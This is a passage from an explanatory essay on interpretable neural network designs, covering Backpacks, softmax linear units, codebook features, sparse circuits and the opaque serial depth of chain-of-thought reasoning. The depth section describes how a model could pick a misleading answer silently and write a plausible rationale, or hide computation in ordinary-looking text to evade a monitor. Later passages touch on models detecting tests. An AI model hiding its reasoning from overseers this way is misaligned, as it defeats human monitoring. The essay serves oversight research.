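$$0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times (-1.0) + 0.5 = 1.6 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8.$$

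If nothing comes between the sum and the logit, we know without rerunning the model that setting "sports" to zero lowers the logit to exactly 0.2. A layer normalisation there would rescale the other terms when "sports" is removed, so the designer must either omit the normalisation or take the sum after it.

The calculation starts from the 0.8, so it doesn't show why "sports" got 0.8 instead of 0.1. That was determined earlier in the network, possibly in dozens of ordinary layers. The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, and 124 million of them belong to a standard transformer that calculates the sense weights. We can see that a sense of "science" had a large weight in a sentence, but to learn why, we would have to interpret that transformer.

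The arithmetic also does not depend on whether the label is accurate. If gender had leaked into "sports", as in the first hiring network, the logit would still fall by exactly 1.6.

Removing "sports" may not lower the probability of "match". To convert logits into probabilities, the model compares the logits of all the words, and "sports" contributes to the other words' logits too. If "goal" is the only alternative and has a logit of 1.0, "match" starts with a probability of 69 per cent. If "sports" had no effect on "goal", removing it would cut the probability of "match" to 31 per cent. But if each unit of "sports" adds 3.0 to the logit of "goal", removing "sports" lowers that logit by 2.4, to −1.4, and the probability of "match" rises to 83 per cent although its own logit has fallen. Predicting probabilities therefore requires the contributions to every word that is a serious competitor.

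The sum guarantees even less about later tokens. After the model picks a word, it adds the word to the text and calculates a new final state from the whole text. If the text is still about football, "sports" can be 0.8 again at the next position. Keeping "sports" at zero throughout would lower its direct contribution every time, but the words the model then chose would change all its later states in ways the sum doesn't cover.

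Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is. They claim a mechanistic guarantee whose usefulness depends on how well the senses specialise. They noticed that sense 10 of stereotyped professions such as "nurse" and "CEO" favours one pronoun, and tested prompts in which both "he" and "she" would fit. On average, the likelier pronoun was 4.34 times as probable as the other. Setting sense 10 of the profession to zero reduced the ratio to 2.88, where 1 would mean no bias. The equations guaranteed that this would remove sense 10's contribution, but much of the bias remained because sense 10 had not specialised enough to be its only source.

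The interface required extra parameters. The 170-million-parameter Backpack predicted text about as well as a plain transformer with 124 million parameters, but it scored lower on a test of English grammar (76.3 against 81.9).

### The longest chain of steps between words

The ordinary transformer's architecture also guarantees a limit on how long the model can compute without writing anything down. When a transformer generates text, attention lets each layer read what lower layers calculated at earlier positions, so hidden results can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never back down. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as frozen at the depth that produced them. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer. Any chain of calculations that avoids the text can therefore pass through at most as many layers as the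 network has, however long the text is.

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, some intermediate results have to pass through that text. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn it into a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers, and mark the points where a person can read the intermediate result. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

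Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs, then two, then one. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of any valid circuit is an upper limit on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated tokens as the readable points in Google's Gemma 3 models and calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest.

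Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens. For 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, this is $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Most of the steps go into adding up long lists of numbers, so the depth is far smaller as an amount of reasoning than it sounds. Sheffield and colleagues, who did the work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found no openly published model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and little growth over recent years.

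### Why the text can still mislead

The limit forces long reasoning to pass through the text, but the text need not describe that reasoning. A decision to mislead may take very few steps, so a model could choose an answer within one pass through its layers, for a reason it never writes down, and then write a plausible argument for it. The text could also carry results in a form that readers misunderstand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can in principle hide computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect training a model to do so would eventually work.

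The case for trusting the text is that a model trained to predict human writing will tend to use words as people do, because doing so improved its predictions. Further training that rewards only correct answers weakens this argument. Tests cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give some support. In these tests, models could do a task well only by writing out their reasoning, and they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read it. These results were measured in particular models, whereas the limit on depth holds for any weights.

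Sheffield and colleagues count a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if it can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, and if nobody has modified it to treat the tokens as some other type of data. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can check these conditions before training starts. But the measure deliberately ignores how the text turns out, so a model's depth on this definition stays the same even if later training makes its reasoning illegible.

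### Designs that reason in hidden states

The limit depends on the token being the only thing fed back to the bottom of the network, and several recent designs feed back more. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would multiply the opaque depth by a thousand, from 5,160 to more than five million in the 60-layer example. A looped transformer repeats its layers several times for each token, so its depth grows with the number of loops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit in terms of layers, dimensions and tokens for a model that can store hidden states in a lasting memory and process them again later.

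The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues is harder to recognise from outside, because it still writes ordinary text. At each step its input is

$$\mathbf{u}_t = (W^H \mathbf{h}_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G \mathbf{e}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector of the token just written, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the top-layer state that produced it, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In effect, the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. Models of a billion parameters matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, at almost no extra cost per word. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, which is what one would expect if some of the work had moved into the hidden channel. Developers thus have a commercial reason to give up the guarantee.

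Wang and colleagues state that their design doesn't make generation asymptotically deeper, since $T$ tokens and $L$ layers allow on the order of $TL$ steps with or without the new channel. Sheffield and colleagues list the same design among those that raise depth the most. Both are right, because the new channel lets the whole path stay hidden. In a standard transformer, a path of length $TL$ has to pass through every token along the way, so the longest hidden stretch is $L$ layers.

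For some designs, the answer depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes, carrying hidden information from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read this information, and 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count the information as unreadable. They acknowledge that researchers can often work out what it encodes, but expect this to get harder as models grow. Even if they are wrong, the assurance would be of a different kind, because it would depend on how well people had interpreted one set of trained weights.

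The question has already come up for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Sheffield and colleagues report that its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they say it is unclear why its reasoning is harder to monitor.

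## Look for meanings the readable units leave out

Some designers choose arithmetic that tends to give each unit a single meaning during training. They don't supply a list of concepts, so people have to look at what activates each unit after training and describe it. Even if every description is accurate, the network may hold other information in places that nobody has described, so a reader needs to know what information bypasses the readable units as well as what those units carry.

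### Neurons that compete

In an ordinary MLP, each neuron applies its function to its own total, regardless of the other neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons of a layer compete. If neuron $i$ has the total $x_i$, its activation is

$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The neurons' fractions add up to 1, and neurons with larger totals get larger fractions, so neurons that are active together reduce each other's output. For example, the patterns $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ have equal length, but the formula turns them into about $(1.42, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The pattern in a single neuron keeps 71 per cent of its length, while the one spread over four neurons keeps 25 per cent. A feature therefore has more effect on later layers if it has a neuron to itself, which should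 discourage superposition.

This change alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation after the new function, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To find out whether the neurons were still readable, some of the researchers judged 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and spent a minute or two looking for a rule that covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60 per cent of the new neurons and 35 per cent of ordinary ones. Some rules were quite specific, such as one neuron that responded to numbers only when they counted people,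 and three that responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the rates were 42 and 33 per cent. With 60 neurons from each model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

The normalisation step complicates these results. It divides all the activations in a layer by a measure of their spread, so multiplying every activation by the same number makes no difference to its output. The sum at the bottom of the SoLU formula is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the normalisation cancels it:

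$$\text{LN}\big(\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})\big) = \text{LN}\big(\mathbf{x} \odot e^{\mathbf{x}}\big).$$

People inspect the activations before normalisation, where a widely spread pattern looks weak. The next layer receives them afterwards, when the pattern may have regained its strength. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is how the models kept features that have no neuron of their own. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This evidence is informal because he knew which examples were which, but it fits with the models catching up with ordinary ones in performance once they could store features in superposition again.

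In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their test. It covers only strong activations, and a neuron with one meaning when strongly active may have other meanings when weakly active. They think the test is probably a poor guide for designing architectures whose neurons each have a single meaning.

### The risk of false confidence

Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the readable activations might wrongly believe they understood all the features. The first hiring network posed the same danger, because its explanation looked complete. If a partly readable network leads people to stop checking, they could be worse off than with an ordinary network, which they know they can't read.

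There is also a reason to expect hidden content in the designs people adopt. If networks perform well partly because of superposition, a design that prevents it will perform worse. Designers who insist on matching the performance of ordinary networks will then tend to keep designs that still allow it. The history of softmax linear units fits this pattern, although it is only one case.

The best reply is that people can measure hidden content if they know where it could be. Comparing activations before and after normalisation does this crudely, and it was possible because the architecture showed where to look. Elhage and colleagues still consider their design an improvement because they understood many features in it that they couldn't find in ordinary models, especially in the first MLP layer. I accept that for research, but for safety the amount of hidden content can be a poor guide to its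 importance, since whether someone is testing the model takes up only one bit.

### When a second dataset changes the description

A description can also fail because of the text people examined when writing it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the passages that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. On one dataset, the neurons seemed to encode simple concepts, but the apparent concepts changed when the researchers ran the same model on a different dataset. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from the different datasets as entirely unrelated.

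The three colours stored in two neurons show how this can happen. The second neuron has the value $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(g-b)$. On pictures with only red and green, it measures green perfectly. On pictures with only red and blue, it measures blue with the sign reversed. Each dataset supports a simple description of the neuron that leaves out its response to the missing colour.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice for neurons that promote one particular next token. It takes each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. It also argues that such neurons are less prone to the illusion because their effect on the output is tied to one token. But it studies them only near their maximum activation, so it does not show what they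 do when weakly active.

### Codes that are either on or off

A unit that can only be on or off has no weak activations in which a meaning could go unnoticed. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) insert a library of vectors, called codes, at chosen points in a trained network. At each point, the network finds the $k$ codes closest in direction to the activation vector and replaces the vector with their sum. Each code is either in the sum at a fixed size or absent. Further training then adapts both the network and the codes to this restriction.

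We can calculate how much information gets through. Choosing $k$ codes from a library of $C$ gives at most

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

A code chosen from 10,000 carries up to 14 bits, and a set of eight carries up to 91. An ordinary vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 16,384. The restriction is looser for a whole layer. The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues built has 16 attention heads in each layer, each with its own library of codes, so the attention part can pass on up to 1,456 bits per token.

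Their clearest test used an artificial language in which a sequence moves between 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors. The network had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, yet many codes corresponded to single states. When such a code was active, the sequence was in the matching state 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neuron. Replacing one state's codes with another's shifted the network's prediction almost entirely to the second state's successors, which shows that the network used the codes to make its predictions.

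But the analysed model allowed only one code at a time, and just 64 per cent of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at a time recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but the reader then had 128 codes to consider at every point. In the later layers, states that led to similar predictions also began to share codes, so one code could stand for several states.

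The results on ordinary text were similar. With eight codes per attention head, a model of 410 million parameters predicted 46.7 per cent of next tokens correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent for the original. A plain model of 160 million parameters did as well as the one with codes. The codes were useful for steering. Switching on the football codes raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent.

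This model had codes only in its attention heads. Its MLPs could add anything to the residual stream, so the unread information could easily have travelled through them. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that a code might represent several features, or that a feature might be represented only by a combination of codes. They think the simple rule for choosing codes makes complex combinations difficult. The position where a code is active can also mislead. One code that seemed to represent fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" right beside it.

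### Labelled channels with unlabelled contents

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with a fixed number of channels. In the version that Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, analysed, each of the 12 layers has 32 channels, and each channel has a learned vector called a prototype. Every token writes to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from them by a similar comparison. Channel $k$ holds a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote:

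$$\mathbf{m}_k = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_k(\mathbf{x}_j)\, V\mathbf{x}_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_k(\mathbf{x}_j)}.$$

Here $V\mathbf{x}_j$ is the content token $j$ writes, $w_k(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is the share of it that goes to channel $k$, and $\beta_k$ sets how fast old content fades. Averaging unrelated content in one channel would blur it, so the designers expected each channel to specialise.

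Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 count the unrelated themes in the ten passages that most activated each prototype. Prototypes averaged 3.86 themes, fewer than the 5.02 for the attention heads of an ordinary transformer. But a unit with nearly four unrelated themes is still polysemantic, and the test again used only the strongest activations. Some prototypes had a clear effect. Disrupting one that responded to women reduced the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6 per cent, though by only 3.1 per cent on average, and hardly affected the model's general performance.

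A channel's label identifies which tokens write to it, but not what they write. In the larger model the content passes through 256 unrestricted numbers, and the MLPs and the residual stream are also unrestricted. In an experiment that bears on how much the routing matters, Yordanov and colleagues changed a sentence slightly, for example by adding a typo, and measured how much the predictions shifted. Then they forced the changed sentence to use the original's routing, which should have undone the shift if the routing had caused it. The average share of the shift removed was close to zero, and it was slightly negative for several types of change. However, the average size of the shift fell for five of the seven types, by 19 per cent for punctuation. Yordanov and colleagues read the experiment as support for the prototypes' role, but they also say that negative values suggest other pathways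 dominate, and they warn against trusting the labels too much.

The model had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In smaller models, the gap widened as the text got longer, which Yordanov and colleagues attribute to the limited room in the channels.

### Two streams and separate heads

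Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, leave attention in place and restrict where each part of the network can write. They split the residual stream into a sum,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{x}_e.$$

Attention adds only to the token stream $\mathbf{x}_t$, and the MLPs add only to the context stream $\mathbf{x}_e$. The design also limits how attention heads mix their contents. In the strictest version, each head works alone. In the recommended version, heads can exchange contents, but a single number sets how much each head takes from another. Six heads therefore need a table of 36 numbers, which a person can read, whereas an ordinary layer of the same size would use a matrix of over 266,000 numbers.

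In models of 29 million parameters trained on school materials, making all heads independent raised the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 8 per cent, while the recommended mixing raised it by 2.5 per cent. These percentages are on a different scale from the Prototype Transformer's. The 8 per cent increase in loss is an increase of over 20 per cent in perplexity. The comparison leaves out the effect of splitting the stream, because the baseline already had two streams. In a separate, shorter experiment, the split raised the loss by about 3 per cent.

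In the recommended design, information can bypass the readable units in several ways. The MLPs can mix information from all the heads without restriction. Attention moves content only from the token stream, but it computes its weights from both streams. An MLP's output can therefore change which words the model reads from, and the table of 36 numbers doesn't show this effect.

Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn to show that the two do different work. The loss rose by 36 per cent without the token stream and by 9.5 per cent without the context stream. The model therefore relies more on the token stream, but we learn very little from this about what either stream means. Some of the 36 per cent may also reflect the model's unfamiliarity with an empty stream, since replacing the token stream with random word vectors raised the loss by only 28 per cent. The paper's text nevertheless describes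 that replacement as the more damaging change. The experiments do show heads becoming more specialised. In the version with independent attention heads, one head picked out the word a pronoun referred to in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for heads in the dense version.

### No way around the code, for half the network

The ParityTransformer gives the firmest guarantee of the four newer designs. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, place a sparse code in front of every MLP. The MLP receives only

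$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, \boldsymbol{\phi}_i,$$

where $S$ is a small set of active features, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ is its direction. Whatever the weights are, nothing can affect the MLP without appearing in this list.

Storing and searching a huge list of directions in every layer would be very slow, so the program calculates most of them from the feature's number. The entries of such a direction differ only in sign. An entry is positive if certain binary digits of the feature's number include an even number of ones, and negative if they include an odd number. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first two digits is negative because they include a single one. The design itself limits interference between directions. Mack and colleagues prove that with 2,048 dimensions, the overlap between any two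 is at most about 0.04, where 1 would mean they were identical.

The guarantee covers only the MLPs. Attention reads the full residual stream and the final logits depend on it, so information can reach the output without entering the code. Mack and colleagues tried putting the code before attention as well. That model predicted text about equally well, but its features were less readable, and they did not pursue that version.

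The strengths $a_i$ can also carry hidden information, since they are ordinary numbers and can be negative. The researchers found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually meant unrelated things, so they count each feature as two. That solves the problem for signs, but a later layer could also treat weak and strong values differently. Tamkin and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason to prefer codes that are only on or off.

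On three tasks that earlier researchers had analysed, changing a few features in the ParityTransformer flipped the answer more often than changing the same number of sparse autoencoder features in an ordinary model. But the ParityTransformer's features were harder to describe, scoring 0.796 on an automated test of descriptions, compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two types of autoencoder. A guarantee that the model uses its features evidently doesn't make them easy to name. Mack and colleagues also estimate that training a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary transformer of similar ability, mostly because it needs 6.7 times as much text.

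### How to look for what is missing

The weaknesses of these designs suggest a procedure for checking any network whose units people claim to have read:

1. Trace every route from the input to the output that avoids the described units. Include routes that carry no content themselves but influence where attention looks.
2. Test each description on weak and strong activations, both signs, and at least two different datasets. Include passages that contain the supposed concept but leave the unit inactive, because a list of the strongest activations will never show them.
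3. Choose two inputs that get different answers. Run the second while holding the readable units at their values from the first. Suppose the logit of "she" minus that of "he" is 2.0 for the first input and −1.0 for the second. If holding the readable units moves the second result only to −0.25, they account for a quarter of the difference.
4. Do the reverse, holding the other routes at their values from the first input while the readable units respond to the second. A result of 0.8 would mean that those routes account for 60 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent then depends on both changing together. Repeat this with many pairs, since one pair may be unusual or may put the network in a state it never met in training.
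5. Train a probe on the hidden routes for the specific facts that matter, such as whether the model has recognised a test. If the probe succeeds, alter that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

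## Trace a behaviour through a sparse circuit

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every channel (entry) of the residual stream, so following every route by hand is impractical. With 2,048 channels, a single neuron has 4,096 connections. A person could follow the routes if training left each neuron with only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). (This team is separate from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who surveyed intrinsic interpretability.) The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cited these networks as its evidence of progress.

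### Training with most weights at zero

The networks are small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps a limited number of weights in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, the weights 0.9, −0.05, −0.3 and 0.02 would become 0.9, 0, −0.3 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The limit starts high and falls over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero in the sparsest networks. At most points in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations are passed on.

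With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many channels or neurons. The design fixes the number of connections, and training determines where they go. After training, you can list every channel a neuron reads from directly, and the list is the same for every input. Other channels can still affect the neuron indirectly, because the network rescales the whole vector before each layer and keeps only the top quarter of activations.

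### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

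To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The program looks for the settings that minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes left on}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a node. Since a switch has no intermediate positions, the program pretends that each one is a smooth slope when it works out which way to move. The result is the smallest circuit it can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

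On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those the same program found in dense networks with equal loss on Python code. They were sufficient for the tasks, since the networks still chose correctly with every other node fixed at its average. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuit. Widening a network without adding non-zero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

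The two tests suggest that specialisation is nearly complete, because the circuit can do the task alone and the other nodes cannot. They don't show that it is exclusive, because the circuit's nodes might also contribute to other tasks, just as Ana in the payroll example might also answer the telephone.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the match determines how much of each token's value it passes along. In this circuit, the query, key and value are each a single number.

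1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value. The query is always about the same positive number, so the head looks at the opening mark and copies its type.
3. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

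Suppose the query times the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The mark then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.94. If the value is −1 for a single quotation mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head's output is −0.94, and the network closes the string with a single quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues tested one simplification in this account on general Python code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while switching off the output raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore captures most of what the query does but misses about 18 per cent of the effect.

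The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes had a single meaning throughout the training text, and others did not. With only 32 edges left to explain, the researchers are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit without starting from a task.

### Counting brackets

A second task is to close a list in Python. A flat list needs one closing bracket, while the end of a list inside another list needs two. The circuit for this task averages instead of counting:

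1. The vector for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 combines into a single bracket detector.
2. The head gives every earlier token about the same weight, so its output is the detector's average over the text so far. The network treats this average as the depth of the list.
3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the network writes two brackets.

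Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If two of ten tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, so the network closes both lists. If only one is, the average is 0.1, so it closes one list.

This account predicts two kinds of mistake. If a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, two of the ten tokens are again opening brackets, and the network should write one closing bracket too many. If a nested list is long, with its two opening brackets among, say, forty tokens, the average is only 0.05, and the network should write one too few. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the network made both mistakes. On long lists, its errors closely followed the strength of the depth channel. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, although nobody had examined their circuits.

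I find this more convincing than the small size of the circuits. A small circuit may fit the examples used to find it and still be wrong elsewhere, whereas these predictions were about unfamiliar inputs and the whole network.

But the circuit in the diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They removed these by hand because they seemed to repeat or amplify signals already in the circuit, and scaled up two remaining nodes to compensate. In one check, they replaced a removed signal with a linear function of the signal it seemed to repeat. This raised the loss by 0.0007, while deleting the signal raised it by 0.004, so the signal was mostly but not entirely redundant. The researchers warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

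A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, has seven attention channels and 100 edges to the rest of the network. For both harder tasks, Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without data from the task. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took about a day to interpret.

### Limits of the sparse networks

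Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips quickly multiply solid blocks of numbers, but zeros scattered through a block save almost no work. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that the gap can't be eliminated, and that sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the networks interpretable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to train a new model is a downside, which they accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

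Some nodes still have several meanings, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. Many also carry information in how strongly they activate. The channel for list depth, for example, has different levels for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. When the researchers forced every node to take only two values, the circuits still worked for only some of the tasks.

Replacing nodes with their average values is also a weak test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the whole network computes. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It first replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values the node takes on other text, and it also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits do not fully pass this test. In early experiments, the first step alone was much harder to pass than the test with averages.

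### Circuits that pruning invents

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer networks that predict simple English stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the result was weaker on a third. Drori then looked for signs that pruning had produced circuits the networks did not use.

The clearest sign came from a nonsense task, in which the pruned network had to output "when" after "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same sentence about Leo. No network would have learned this rule from stories, yet the pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

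Other circuits worked differently from the networks they came from. Before pruning, one head attended mainly to the name, but afterwards it attended equally to every token. Another node was positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names afterwards.

The most practical problem was that many pruned circuits failed on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the gender opposite to the second name also gives the right pronoun. The full network was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit with a low enough loss, but many of those circuits used the shortcut and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

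Rescaling may explain part of this. Pruning removes most of what goes into the final vector, and the network's normalisation step then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes that hardly mattered in the full network can then determine the answer. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger, and the change did not reliably fix their mistakes on new sentences.

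Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They weaken the 16-fold figure, which depends on pruning, but not the two bracket predictions, which held in the unpruned network. One commenter on the post suggests a harder test, in which a second program searches for excluded nodes whose ablation makes the circuit fail.

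### Describing one weight at a time

One can avoid pruning for a task by asking when a single weight matters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked this of non-zero weights from the MLP layers of the OpenAI network, one of Drori's sparse networks and two dense networks.

The researchers set a weight to zero, ran the network on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed most. From those passages, a language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict the tokens at which the weight matters. For one weight, the best function returned "true" at the words "import" and "from".

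To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true. If $L_0$ is the network's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored at those tokens, the function's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3402, a recovery of 80 per cent. Restoring it everywhere else instead might lower the loss only to 2.3409, a recovery of 10 per cent. The function passes both recovery tests, because the first figure must be at least 75 per cent and the second at most 25. The function must also be true at no more than half of all tokens, because one that was always true would give full recovery without explaining anything.

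The researchers then tested the best function for each weight on new text. The criterion for the table's last column is a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Network | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, English stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, English stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

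*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse networks and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the easier test. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent, which matches neither column.

The difference between sparse and dense networks is convincing because it grows under the harder test. But even in the best network, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zero weights, which do nothing, when they say that the great majority of a sparse network's parameters have explanations.

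The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of them depend on one token or its neighbours, so a weight that matters throughout an open string would fail even if its role were simple. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. Still, examining single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's label omits. One neuron in the Python network seemed to detect numbers, but several of its nine input weights responded to numbers of different lengths, such as two or three digits.

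### Bridges to dense models

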